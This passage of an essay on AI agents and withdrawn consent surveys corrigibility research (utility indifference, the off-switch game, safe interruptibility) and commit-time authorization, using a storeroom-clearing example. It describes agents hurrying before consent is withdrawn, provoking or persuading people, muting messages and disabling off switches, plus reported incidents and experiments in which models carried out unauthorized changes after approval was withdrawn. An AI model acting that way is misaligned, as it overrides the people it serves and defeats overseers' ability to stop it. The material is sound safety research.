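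In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prefer removing an agent's motive to influence people to penalizing each tactic, such as flattery or silence, separately. An agent that still has the motive, they argue, will look for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

The motive disappears if the agent earns the same whether or not Bea withdraws. This idea, called utility indifference, comes from Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that acquire new values over time, and notes that an agent's existing values can lead it to manipulate how it acquires the new ones. The remedy is to compensate the agent for the change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its ordinary task utility U_N if nobody presses a shutdown button. If somebody does, it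 receives a utility U_S for shutting down properly, plus a correction f. With Bea's withdrawal in place of the button, the correction is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no withdrawal};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{withdrawal};\, a_1]$$

where a_1 is what the agent does before it learns whether she withdraws. Suppose delay is free and U_S gives the agent 0 for leaving the letters alone. Then f is 10, and waiting three days earns 0.825 × 10 + 0.175 × 10 = 10 units, the same as shredding now. The correction is already fixed by the time Bea withdraws, so it doesn't affect what the agent does next. The agent follows U_S and leaves the letters alone.

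The payment has to be exact. If the agent received 5 units on withdrawal, waiting would earn it 9.125 and it would still gain by hurrying. If it received 15, waiting would earn it about 10.9 and it would gain by provoking Bea into withdrawing. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a payment set too low or too high creates these incentives.

Even a reward that exactly compensates the agent for withdrawal only makes it indifferent to withdrawal. If each day of waiting lowers its reward by 1 unit, the agent gets 7 units after three days whether or not Bea withdraws, so it still prefers to shred the letters now for 10. Soares and colleagues prove that before the button is pressed, their agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody will press it. The chance of losing Bea's permission therefore gives the agent no reason to hurry, but it also ignores the chance that she will regret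 giving permission. A designer would have to address that separately, such as with a penalty for permitted acts that she may later regret.

The agent also has no reason to keep withdrawal possible. Suppose it hires a collection firm's agent to shred the letters on the third day, and setting up a link to pass on any message from Bea lowers its utility by 0.1 units. The agent gets 9.9 with the link and 10 without it, so it leaves the link out. A severe penalty in U_S for shredding the letters after she withdraws doesn't change this. If U_S gives −60 for that outcome, f rises to 70 and the agent still gets 10. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy building machinery and would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop command.

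Their other objection is that the agent can gain by arranging when the button is pressed. Suppose it earns 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it earns 5 on average. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the correction gives it 10 units for tails as well. Similarly, the storeroom agent could gain by provoking Bea into withdrawing consent whenever the shelf turned out to be too damp to use.

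### Rewarding the agent as if it could refuse

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route to a similar result. The designer first gives the agent a free way to refuse changes to its goal, then rewards each action as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ if it accepts:

$$R_C(s,a,i) = Q(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \delta\cdot[\,i=\text{accept}\,]$$

Q is the future reward that the original goal would bring. The designer gives the agent the reward R_C when it chooses its action, before anything happens, and the agent looks no further ahead than that reward.

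Suppose the van comes on the third day, delay carries no penalty, and the agent can spend 1 unit of effort to ensure that Bea won't withdraw. Under the plain consent rule, persuading her earns 9 units and leaving her alone earns 8.25, so the agent persuades her. If it could refuse her withdrawal, leaving her alone would earn 10 and persuading her would earn 9. Hudson's reward keeps the values of 10 and 9 and adds δ for accepting, so the best choice is to leave her alone and accept whatever she decides. The method worked in gridworlds, and a version written into language models' prompts made them much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

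Hudson points out that the method does not discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so. Keeping quiet about Bea's right to withdraw is one example. If telling her takes any effort, the agent does slightly better by saying nothing. Hudson answers that the original goal should itself reward keeping people informed, which leaves the designer to specify what Bea needs to know. The method also requires that the agent actually be able to refuse, and only the bonus stops it from doing so. For Bea's letters, a designer would want the harm limit to block a refusal as well.

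Other recent proposals rank the ability to stop the agent above any task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the task last among several utilities, so no amount of task reward can make up for lowering the probability that a shutdown succeeds. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the shutdown command a value that doesn't depend on the task, so blocking it is always the worse choice. An agent of this kind would give up 0.1 units for the link to the collection firm. But shredding the letters always ends Bea's chance to withdraw in time, so an agent that ranked that chance above every task could never shred anything, even with her settled consent. The designer would have to specify when the chance may lapse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also shows that staying responsive to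 people and benefiting them are logically independent, so an agent may obey every withdrawal and still do harm before one arrives.

### Treating withdrawal as evidence

Utility indifference leaves the agent with no interest in what Bea decides. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a reason to want her decision. Its robot tries to serve a person's interests but is unsure what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off. If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

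In the storeroom example, suppose Bea wants the shelf herself, so the gain of 10 and the possible loss of 60 are both hers. Shredding at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 60) = −2 units, and never shredding is worth 0. If the agent could wait until she was certain, it would shred only in the 80% of cases where she doesn't mind, which is worth 8. Waiting just three days is worth 6.75, before subtracting any loss from the delay, because a 2.5% chance remains that she will change her mind too late. The agent now has a positive reason to wait and to remind her that she can withdraw.

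Thorstad similarly argues that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may have bad results. An agent that cares about people's preferences may also want to comply simply because they prefer it. Thorstad compares this with a dog that likes to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. This answers the worry that an agent will ignore Bea once she has spoken. It doesn't address whether the agent will hurry to finish before she speaks, since a dog that always drops food on command can still learn to swallow it quickly.

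The off-switch argument fails if the agent is sure that it knows Bea's interests. If it is certain that shredding is worth 10 to her, any withdrawal looks like a mistake. Waiting three days is then worth 8.25, and the agent is back where it started. For an agent whose beliefs about the value of an action form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the advantage of waiting as

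$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it becomes better for them, and C is the event that they overrule the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if stops came at random. As the agent becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and only that loss remains. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

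This is reasonable for a toddler, but it makes Bea's authority depend on her judgement. Bea may withdraw consent for a mistaken reason, like Bethany with her garden gnome. An agent that treats her refusal only as evidence will discount the refusal when it thinks she is mistaken. Making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

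An agent that is unsure only how to achieve its goal can still have reason to resist being stopped. Soares and colleagues imagine one that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants would work better. It would study the question, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if an agent can learn about a person's interests from something other than the person's attempt to stop it, it may disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In the storeroom, the agent could mute Bea's messages while it read the letters to work out whether she would miss them.

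The agent can also have a reason to hurry when the gains go to other people. If it cares about everyone equally, seven housemates who each gain 10 units again outweigh Bea's loss, so her refusal does not change what the agent thinks is best. The harm limit still stops it from shredding after she withdraws consent, which again gives it a reason to shred before she can. Shredding now is worth 58 units on average, compared with 56.25 for waiting three days.

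More recent versions of the game add the burden of consulting people. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the original game as a special case, the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask. It learns to ask from its rewards rather than from uncertainty about the person's interests, so the designer has to reward asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes the burdens of both asking and overseeing, and considers people who cannot see what the agent knows. If they have only an off switch, they may stop a good proposal. Bea may similarly refuse to part with a bundle of old envelopes because the agent hasn't told her that they are empty.

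### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn the value of hurrying from experience, without ever calculating it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The robot learns that going outside often earns nothing and comes to prefer sorting, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it comes to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

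Whether a learner has this property can depend on one detail of how it updates its estimates. After each step, two standard methods move their estimate of an action's value towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here r is the reward, s' is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if someone forces the agent to take it.

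Suppose an agent clears hundreds of storerooms and often waits three days before shredding the papers. In 17.5% of the jobs where it waits, the owner withdraws consent and an override makes the agent leave the papers alone. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa learns a value of 8.25 for waiting and 10 for shredding at once, so the agent learns to shred at once. Q-learning learns a value of 10 for both. Updating Sarsa with the action the agent would have chosen without the override fixes the problem.

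This result depends on treating each withdrawal as an override of the agent's choice. If the agent instead treats Bea's message as a fact about the world, and shredding earns nothing once the message has arrived, Q-learning also averages the two cases and gets 8.25. Treating the message as an override avoids this averaging, but the agent then still estimates that shredding is worth 10 after she refuses, and only the override stops it from shredding.

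The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. That rules out irreversible effects within a job, so the result applies only if each new storeroom counts as a fresh start. The proof describes behavior in the limit, and overrides in its setup sometimes fail to take effect early on so that the agent can explore. An agent trained this way should make its early mistakes in simulation rather than with real letters. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies one such method, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible without modification.

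Even a learner that meets the definition may not do what Bea needs. If she says on Monday that she will decide by Thursday, the agent should plan for both answers and keep the housemate's rented storage unit until then. An agent that acts as if no interruption will come has no reason to do either. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem with interruptions announced in advance, and suggest that these may need a completely different solution.

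### How withdrawal differs from shutdown

These remedies all began as ways for an operator to switch an agent off or change its goal. Bea isn't the operator, so she has the authority to stop the agent from shredding her letters but not from clearing everyone else's shelves. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the question of who may stop what from whether a stop is technically possible. For instance, anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is plain and stopping is usually safe.

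To stop only what has been forbidden, a system must be able to separate it from the rest of its work. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. If the storeroom agent could stop only by shutting down, Bea's refusal would halt work for all her housemates, who might then pressure her to give in.

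*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that when an action is on hold, the software should suspend only the steps that depend on that action. The agent could then go on selling the chair while it leaves the letters alone. It would have to postpone cancelling the rented storage unit, because that step depends on the shelf being empty.

This difference matters for a remedy based on how long an agent runs. Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent may pass up a longer run in which it could do much more good. But Bea can withdraw her consent without changing how long the agent runs, and among runs of the same length, the agent would still prefer those in which she never withdraws it.

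Utility indifference needs adjusting too. With separate permissions for the boxes, the chair and the letters, Bea can withdraw consent in seven different combinations, and the agent needs the right compensating reward for each. She can also consent again, which an agent that is still clearing the storeroom, unlike one that has been shut down, could exploit. If it receives 10 units when she withdraws permission for the letters, then persuades her to renew it and shreds them for another 10, it has received twice as much as if she had never objected. The designer therefore has to deduct the first reward when she renews her consent.

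## Stopping actions that are already under way

An agent with no motive to hurry may still be unable to stop in time. Suppose the storeroom agent has already ordered a collection firm to shred Bea's letters when she withdraws her consent. The firm's agent has put the job in a queue, and the shredder in the firm's van starts as soon as its control program accepts the order for a sack. Bea sends her message to the storeroom agent, but by then only the shredder's control program can stop the shredding.

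### From Bea's message to the shredder

| Where the job is | Why stopping the storeroom agent may not stop the shredding |
|---|---|
| In the storeroom agent's plan | The agent read Bea's permission earlier and does not check it again |
| With the firm's agent | That agent still has the instructions it received |
| In the firm's queue | The job will run even if both agents have shut down |
| Accepted by the shredder | The commit point has passed |

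Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a delegated agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a worse case, in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running unnoticed. It recommends passing the stop signal down the chain. It also recommends that each agent recheck its authority at every privileged action, because an instruction from another agent does not prove that the person still consents.

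Lost replies can also make an order harder to cancel. If the storeroom agent sends the order and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the firm has the job. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry can then repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. The firm may end up with two jobs for the same sack, and cancelling one leaves the other in the queue.

There may also be few queued actions to cancel when a stop arrives, because agents may not yet have issued most of the harmful ones. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent passed on a faulty schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after an assistant began work. By then, in a typical run, 15 of 81 tasks depended on the schedule, seven faulty lamp commands had taken effect and 13 more were still to come. In seven other workflows, a stop could still have prevented 76 harmful actions, but agents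 had issued only one of them so far, so emptying the queues would have caught almost none.

After the alert, blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 lamp commands, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device prevented all 13 but also halted an agent that had never used the schedule. When the system traced which work depended on the schedule and stopped only that work, it prevented all 13 commands and left the other agent running. The fault was bad data rather than withdrawn consent, but an outdated permission can spread between agents in the same way.

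### Stop buttons that do not stop everything

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and supplies controls for pausing or cancelling them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI, against what users would expect from these controls:

- Nothing takes effect while a run is waiting for approval.
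- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a run does not repeat an effect.
- Nothing more happens once the user has seen that the run is cancelled or has timed out.

No framework met every requirement on the list. The tests used tiny programs without a language model, so the failures came from the frameworks, not from a model's bad judgement.

Five of the six frameworks have a control that requires approval before an action. In all five, this control paused only its own branch of the work, while another action from the same step went ahead. For example, the storeroom agent might ask Bea to approve the shredding and, in the same step, accept a buyer's offer for her chair. She may think everything is paused until she answers, reply "no, stop", and find that the agent has already sold the chair.

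Cancelling was also unreliable. A tool running in a separate thread could finish its work after the framework reported the cancellation. If the tool that orders the van is running when Bea presses cancel, the order can still go out even though her screen shows "cancelled". In some frameworks, a tool's action also took effect after a reported timeout. LangGraph could repeat an action when it resumed because it restarted the interrupted step from the beginning.

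When Khan ran an unmodified framework with real models, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time the model put the approval request and the other action in the same step. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower. In more natural tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

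Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every effect must pass through. It holds effects during a pause, drops those the person rejects, ignores duplicates and blocks anything from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee fails if the agent can act without going through the gate, such as by phoning the collection firm.

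Reports of real incidents show the same problems from the user's side. In the collection of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, three kinds of failure are about stopping or undoing an action:

| What went wrong | Incidents | Of these, agent largely autonomous | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person had no time to step in | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
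| An attempt to stop the agent or take over failed | 42 | 17 | A telecoms firm's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
| Nobody could effectively repair the result | 42 | 20 | An agent clearing one project's cache wiped a whole drive, and attempts to recover the files largely failed |

One incident can appear in several rows, and the counts reflect what people reported, so they do not show how common each failure is. The failed stops include many cases in which a chatbot just continued a conversation after the user objected.

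In many cases, people regained control only by acting outside the conversation with the agent. Summer Yue's agent kept clearing her inbox after she told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to end the process on her computer. Wang and colleagues observe that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one more request for the agent to weigh against others. Bea therefore needs a control that works even if the agent gives her message too little weight.

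### What cancellation leaves running

A stronger control might cancel the task, end the agent's process and revoke its credential, the digital pass that lets it use the firm's service. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why even all three together may not be enough:

| What Bea's side does | What this establishes | What may still lead to shredding |
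|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | The firm's service has accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work that the service has already passed on or prepared |
| Ends the storeroom agent's process | One program has stopped | The firm's agent, queued jobs and timers |
| Revokes the credential | Its issuer no longer accepts that credential | Orders already accepted, and other credentials derived from it |

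The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard for connecting agents to each other, both treat cancellation as a request. Neither can guarantee that the remote work will stop, because it may already be too late to stop it. If an agent has asked a firm to shred documents, a reply of "cancelled" from the firm describes the task's status and does not guarantee that the documents won't be shredded.

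Zhu and Wang give an example in which all three measures succeed and the effect still happens. A queue has already accepted a message from the original task, and a remote worker later acts on it without checking the revoked credential. In the storeroom, the van driver's system would pick up Bea's job on Wednesday even though everything on her side had stopped on Tuesday.

Shutting down the firm's agent as well would close that route, but a housemate may have hired the same agent to shred his old bank statements. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking authority in networks of agents, requires each revocation to name the link that has ended. An agent stays active while it has another valid source of authority and must stop once it has lost them all, even if it belongs to a different organisation. The firm's agent could then continue with the bank statements but would have to leave Bea's letters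 alone.

### Closing every route at the point of effect

Zhu and Wang aim for a state they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. In this state, one withdrawn permission, the "root", can no longer cause new effects through the services the system covers, while work under other permissions continues.

Their method starts by retiring the permission in a central record, so that no agent can use it to create or extend any further authority. They call this the cut. The cut does not stop existing jobs, so each service that can make an effect lasting also installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action depending on the retired permission. For the letters, the fence belongs in the shredder's control program. The fence works even if nobody has found every copy of the order, because each copy must get past it.

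The system must also account for messages in transit. The firm's agent might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a job, and the queue might report that it is empty just before the job arrives. Both reports would be true when made, although a job was on its way. Each handover therefore carries a unique label, and the system checks that every label has exactly one recorded outcome.

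Work may continue under another permission only if that permission is sufficient by itself and the system explicitly switches the work to it. If Bea and her sister jointly own a photo album, and destroying it requires permission from both, the sister's permission is not enough once Bea withdraws hers.

At the end, the system returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means it has closed and accounted for every route. "Not quiescent" means it has found a route still open. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and the system does not count this as a success, however long it waits. If the collection firm takes orders by phone and offers no way to check or block them, Bea gets "indeterminate".

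Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases, and all 17 gave the outcomes they had registered. In the most informative runs, a worker had already scheduled an effect, confirmed a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway:

| What the system did | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | It went through |
| Retired the permission, without a fence | 1 | It went through |
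| Retired the permission and installed the fence | 2 | The fence blocked it |

The fence also held after a restart, and against a process that had loaded the old permission before the cut. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error. This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but not that real services would do the same, because the effects were entries in a local file and no outside company's system took part.

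The method is not claimed to roll back completed effects, erase information that someone has seen or reverse physical consequences. It also allows a gap between the cut and the fence. Suppose Bea withdraws at 9:00, the system retires her permission immediately, the shredder accepts the sack at 9:01 and the fence goes up at 9:02. The system can record the shredding as an effect before the fence and still return "quiescent". But the agent lacked Bea's permission at the commit point, so all 60 units count towards H_Bea under the harm limit.

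### Checking permission at the commit point

The shredder's control program could avoid this gap by checking Bea's permission itself each time it is about to start. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. The service that makes an effect lasting must have at least one complete and current justification for that exact effect, and must check it in the same indivisible operation that carries the effect out. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

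| Evidence | What it establishes | For Bea's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Her permission to shred this bundle still stands |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval have not changed | The bundle holds the same papers as when she agreed |
| Dependency | Whatever had to happen first has happened | Her brother has finished scanning the letters |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The order is for her sack and not the one beside it |
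| Eligibility | The route that produced the request is still open | Nobody has cancelled this collection |

Every policy needs a grant and a binding, and the designer decides which of the others to require. If the designer forgets to require the brother's scans, the check will pass without them.

All the evidence has to belong to the same justification. Suppose on Monday Bea permits the agent to shred a bundle of empty envelopes. On Tuesday her brother adds letters to the bundle, and she gives a second permission that covers the letters too. On Wednesday she withdraws the second permission and forgets about the first.

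A careless program might ask whether Bea has a live permission on record, and find Monday's. It might then ask whether one of her permissions describes the bundle as it is now, and find Tuesday's. Both answers are yes, but no live permission covers the letters. In symbols, if J is a justification and J_k is its evidence of kind k, the program should check the statement on the left and has checked only the one on the right:

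$$\exists J\;\forall k:\; J_k \text{ holds} \qquad\qquad \forall k\;\exists J:\; J_k \text{ holds}$$

Santos-Grueiro prevents the mixture by labeling every piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to. This failure appeared only in cases constructed for the paper, but it could easily arise when someone changes her mind more than once.

An action can proceed on one complete justification, even if others have lapsed. That is sensible when Bea withdraws a permission and later gives a new one, but it would be wrong if another housemate's approval could replace hers. In one of the tests, a change went ahead on a second approver's permission after the first approver had withdrawn, because the policy in that test allowed it. For Bea's letters, the policy should accept permission only from Bea, and a message telling the agent to leave the letters alone should end every permission she has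 given for them, including Monday's.

The check must also be part of the action. If the control program checks at 9:00:00 and starts the blades at 9:00:02, Bea can withdraw consent in between and the blades will still start. Santos-Grueiro tried several defences on three small systems, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised cases for each defence. Checking only the thing about to change, shortly before changing it, let through nine of the 12 unauthorised effects, while a full check inside the operation let through none. Both defences carried out all 12 authorised effects.

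An indivisible check is harder when one organisation records Bea's permission and another runs the shredder. The permission service then issues a reservation, which is a single-use pass for one exact effect that expires after a set time. If Bea withdraws her permission after the service issues a ten-second reservation, the shredder can still use it until the ten seconds are up.

Shorter reservations reduce this risk but may expire before legitimate work is done. In one test with 16 workers sharing a single program, almost none finished within a tenth of a second. When each worker had its own program on a cloud machine, at least 95.5% did, as long as the workers were changing different things. So a withdrawal doesn't have to lag by ten seconds, though an office computer or a van with a poor connection may need longer than a cloud machine.

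### Do agents notice that permission has gone?

These safeguards would matter less if agents reliably checked permission themselves. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing faults that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

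Only one of those five closely resembles withdrawn consent. An OpenClaw action was waiting in a queue when the operator tightened the rules, and it ran anyway. With the fix, the system checks the rules when it delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which still leaves a short gap before the action runs. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

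In a larger experiment, five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew approval or changed another fact that the approval depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool with which it could look up the current status. The table shows how often each model finished the task by making an unauthorised change:

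| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests, and they may not be a fair sample of the tasks.

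The agents' ordinary tools could not show that the owner had withdrawn approval, which partly explains the first column. But an agent could have seen some of the other changes by looking again, and the models still went ahead in most of those cases. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none.

Telling the agent directly worked much better, as long as the notice came in time. Qwen sent 12 of its 15 unauthorised changes in the notice condition together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. If Bea withdraws through an app, the app should therefore alert the agent at once rather than just update a page the agent could check.

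However careful an agent is, it cannot respond to a change that comes after its last decision. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a framework that pauses for approval and then carries out the request without consulting the model again. The owner's facts changed during the pause, and all 28 changes the models had requested went through without authority. In matching runs, an added check inside LangChain, just before the tool ran, blocked all 28.

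The clearest test of withdrawn approval used OpenHands, a system for coding agents. The agents fixed old bugs in a software library and then published the result. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production (the live version), the owner withdrew that approval without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts in total with a service that did not check the approval, and all 12 published to production. In another 12 attempts, the service checked the approval, and none published to production.

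The zero shows only that the check worked, because the service refused any production release without a live grant. The agents' next steps are more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions suggested, and in the other run they stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence. For the storeroom, the test-site results suggest giving the agent an approved fallback, such as leaving the letters in a drawer in Bea's bedroom.

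Ordinary measures of success can hide an agent's failure to stop when approval is withdrawn. In three τ-bench tasks, the owner withdrew approval immediately before the first change to the database. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made the change every time, and the benchmark gave them full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

Commit-time authorization does not guarantee protection for information that an agent has already disclosed. If the agent has posted a photograph of someone's letter in a housemates' chat, checking that person's permission before the next post protects only what the housemates have not yet seen. The agent has to check before it sends the first photograph, because no later step can withhold it.

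### Which steps can still be revised

A stop leaves the agent partway through its task, and it then has to work out how much of what it has done can still change. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users can send new instructions at any time during a run. They sort steps much as Waghmare and Sufi sort tools, and work out what a new instruction costs if it conflicts with a step that the agent has already taken:

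| Kind of step | Storeroom example | Cost of a conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Listing what is on the shelves | None |
| Reversible | Moving a box to the hall | The effort of moving it back |
| Compensable | Selling the chair | Some compensation, which no method can avoid |
| Irreversible | Shredding the letters | The agent cannot fully carry out the new instruction |

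A better planner cannot reduce the last two costs once the agent has taken the step. Zhai and colleagues recommend designing tools whose effects people can undo, and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

They also propose a rule for handling a new instruction. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with it, keeps everything before that step, reverses or compensates for what it can from there on, and makes a new plan. Given that going back further always wastes more work and needs more compensation, restarting at this step keeps both to a minimum.

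Suppose the agent has moved Bea's boxes, sold her chair and put a housemate's suitcase in the space, and Bea then objects to the sale. The boxes stay where they are, and the agent tries to compensate for the sale. But it also takes the suitcase out, although nobody objected to putting it there, because the rule reverses every reversible step after the conflict. If Bea objects only to the agent moving her boxes, the search finds no conflict because that step is reversible, and returning them is left to the new plan.

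In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, agents following this rule did about as well as agents that started again from scratch, while those that started again wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. The tools were simulated and correctly labeled with how far their effects could be undone. With real tools, a wrong label could make the agent skip a conflict or rely on an undo action that does not work.

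Withdrawing consent is also narrower than giving a new instruction about how the task should turn out. Bea can end her permission after the chair has gone without demanding that the agent get it back. The rule can be used to find the steps that conflict with a new goal, but not to decide whether the agent owes her any remedy for a step she had permitted.

### What a prompt stop can do for Bea

Stopping promptly mainly saves work in the case of Bea's boxes. If her message arrives while the agent is carrying one to the hall, the agent can turn round, and if it arrives later, someone can still bring the box back. The message also has to reach any other agent that is helping, or one agent may carry out a box that another has just brought back.

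To prevent the sale of the chair, the stop has to reach the website where the agent advertised it. If the site automatically accepts the first full-price offer, stopping the storeroom agent does not prevent a sale, so the site itself must check that Bea still wants to sell. If the stop arrives before the site accepts an offer, Bea keeps the chair and no more visitors see her phone number. Once the site accepts an offer, the buyer may have a contract. Earlier views of the number cannot be undone.

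How many letters can still be saved depends largely on how many the shredder must finish once it starts. Suppose a sack holds 300 letters, the machine shreds one a second, and Bea withdraws her consent after a minute. If the control program checks her permission before each letter and can stop the blades, it saves nearly all of the remaining 240. If it checks only once, before starting the sack, and cannot stop afterwards, all 240 are shredded too.

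The harm limit does not favour a machine that can stop over one that cannot. If the machine commits to the whole sack at the start, Bea's permission is still in force at every letter's commit point, so none of the loss counts towards H_Bea. A designer could therefore weaken her right to withdraw, without breaching her limit, by moving the commit point earlier. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate requirement that the agent choose the smallest practical steps, with a check before each one.

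Even that check misses anything Bea hasn't told anyone, so the agent may still need to ask her to confirm before the shredder starts.

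## Whether irreversible harms should be open to consent

Asking Bea to confirm before the shredder starts makes sense only if her answer can settle the matter. A designer could instead make her harm limit unwaivable for irreversible effects, and the agent would then keep her letters whatever she said. There are three rules to choose between:

- Under a ban, nobody can waive a limit on irreversible harm.
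- Under a standing-consent rule, people can waive it, but the agent must make sure that their consent still stands at the commit point.
- Under an ordinary-consent rule, the agent may rely on any permission that would do for a reversible harm, such as last week's, and people may declare a permission final.

The formula for H_Bea follows the standing-consent rule, because an effect counts unless she permits it at its commit point.

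### The best case for each rule

One argument for banning irreversible harms even when a person consents is that nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A ban protects Bea if she gave permission in a bad week or if the agent misread her message, though she usually has to give up some shelf space. A ban can also be defended on principle, because if consent is valid only while a person can withdraw it, as Sun argues for consent over the body, then an act that ends the chance to withdraw seems to undermine the consent it relies on.

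The ordinary-consent rule is based on people's authority over their own lives. Arneson sets out Feinberg's version of this view, in order to criticise it, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. For Feinberg, a person's present self is the rightful caretaker of her future interests, so she may save for old age or spend everything today. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, though they know older people tend to regret it. In Feinberg's view, this expected regret is no reason to forbid them to smoke. If Bea may risk her health like this, it would be odd if she could not get rid of some old letters, or tell the agent on Monday that her decision is final.

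The standing-consent rule also leaves the decision to Bea, but her latest decision takes priority. This matters more for the letters than for the boxes, because she cannot save the letters after the commit point, whatever she learns.

### Irreversible effects and irrevocable consent

The argument from principle for a ban confuses irreversible effects, which nobody can undo afterwards, with irrevocable consent, which the person cannot withdraw beforehand. Either can occur without the other:

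| | Bea can withdraw | Bea cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes to the hall | She can cancel the move that morning | The agent moves them even if she objects, but can bring them back the next day |
| Letters to the shredder | She can refuse until the paper reaches the blades | The agent shreds them even if she objects |

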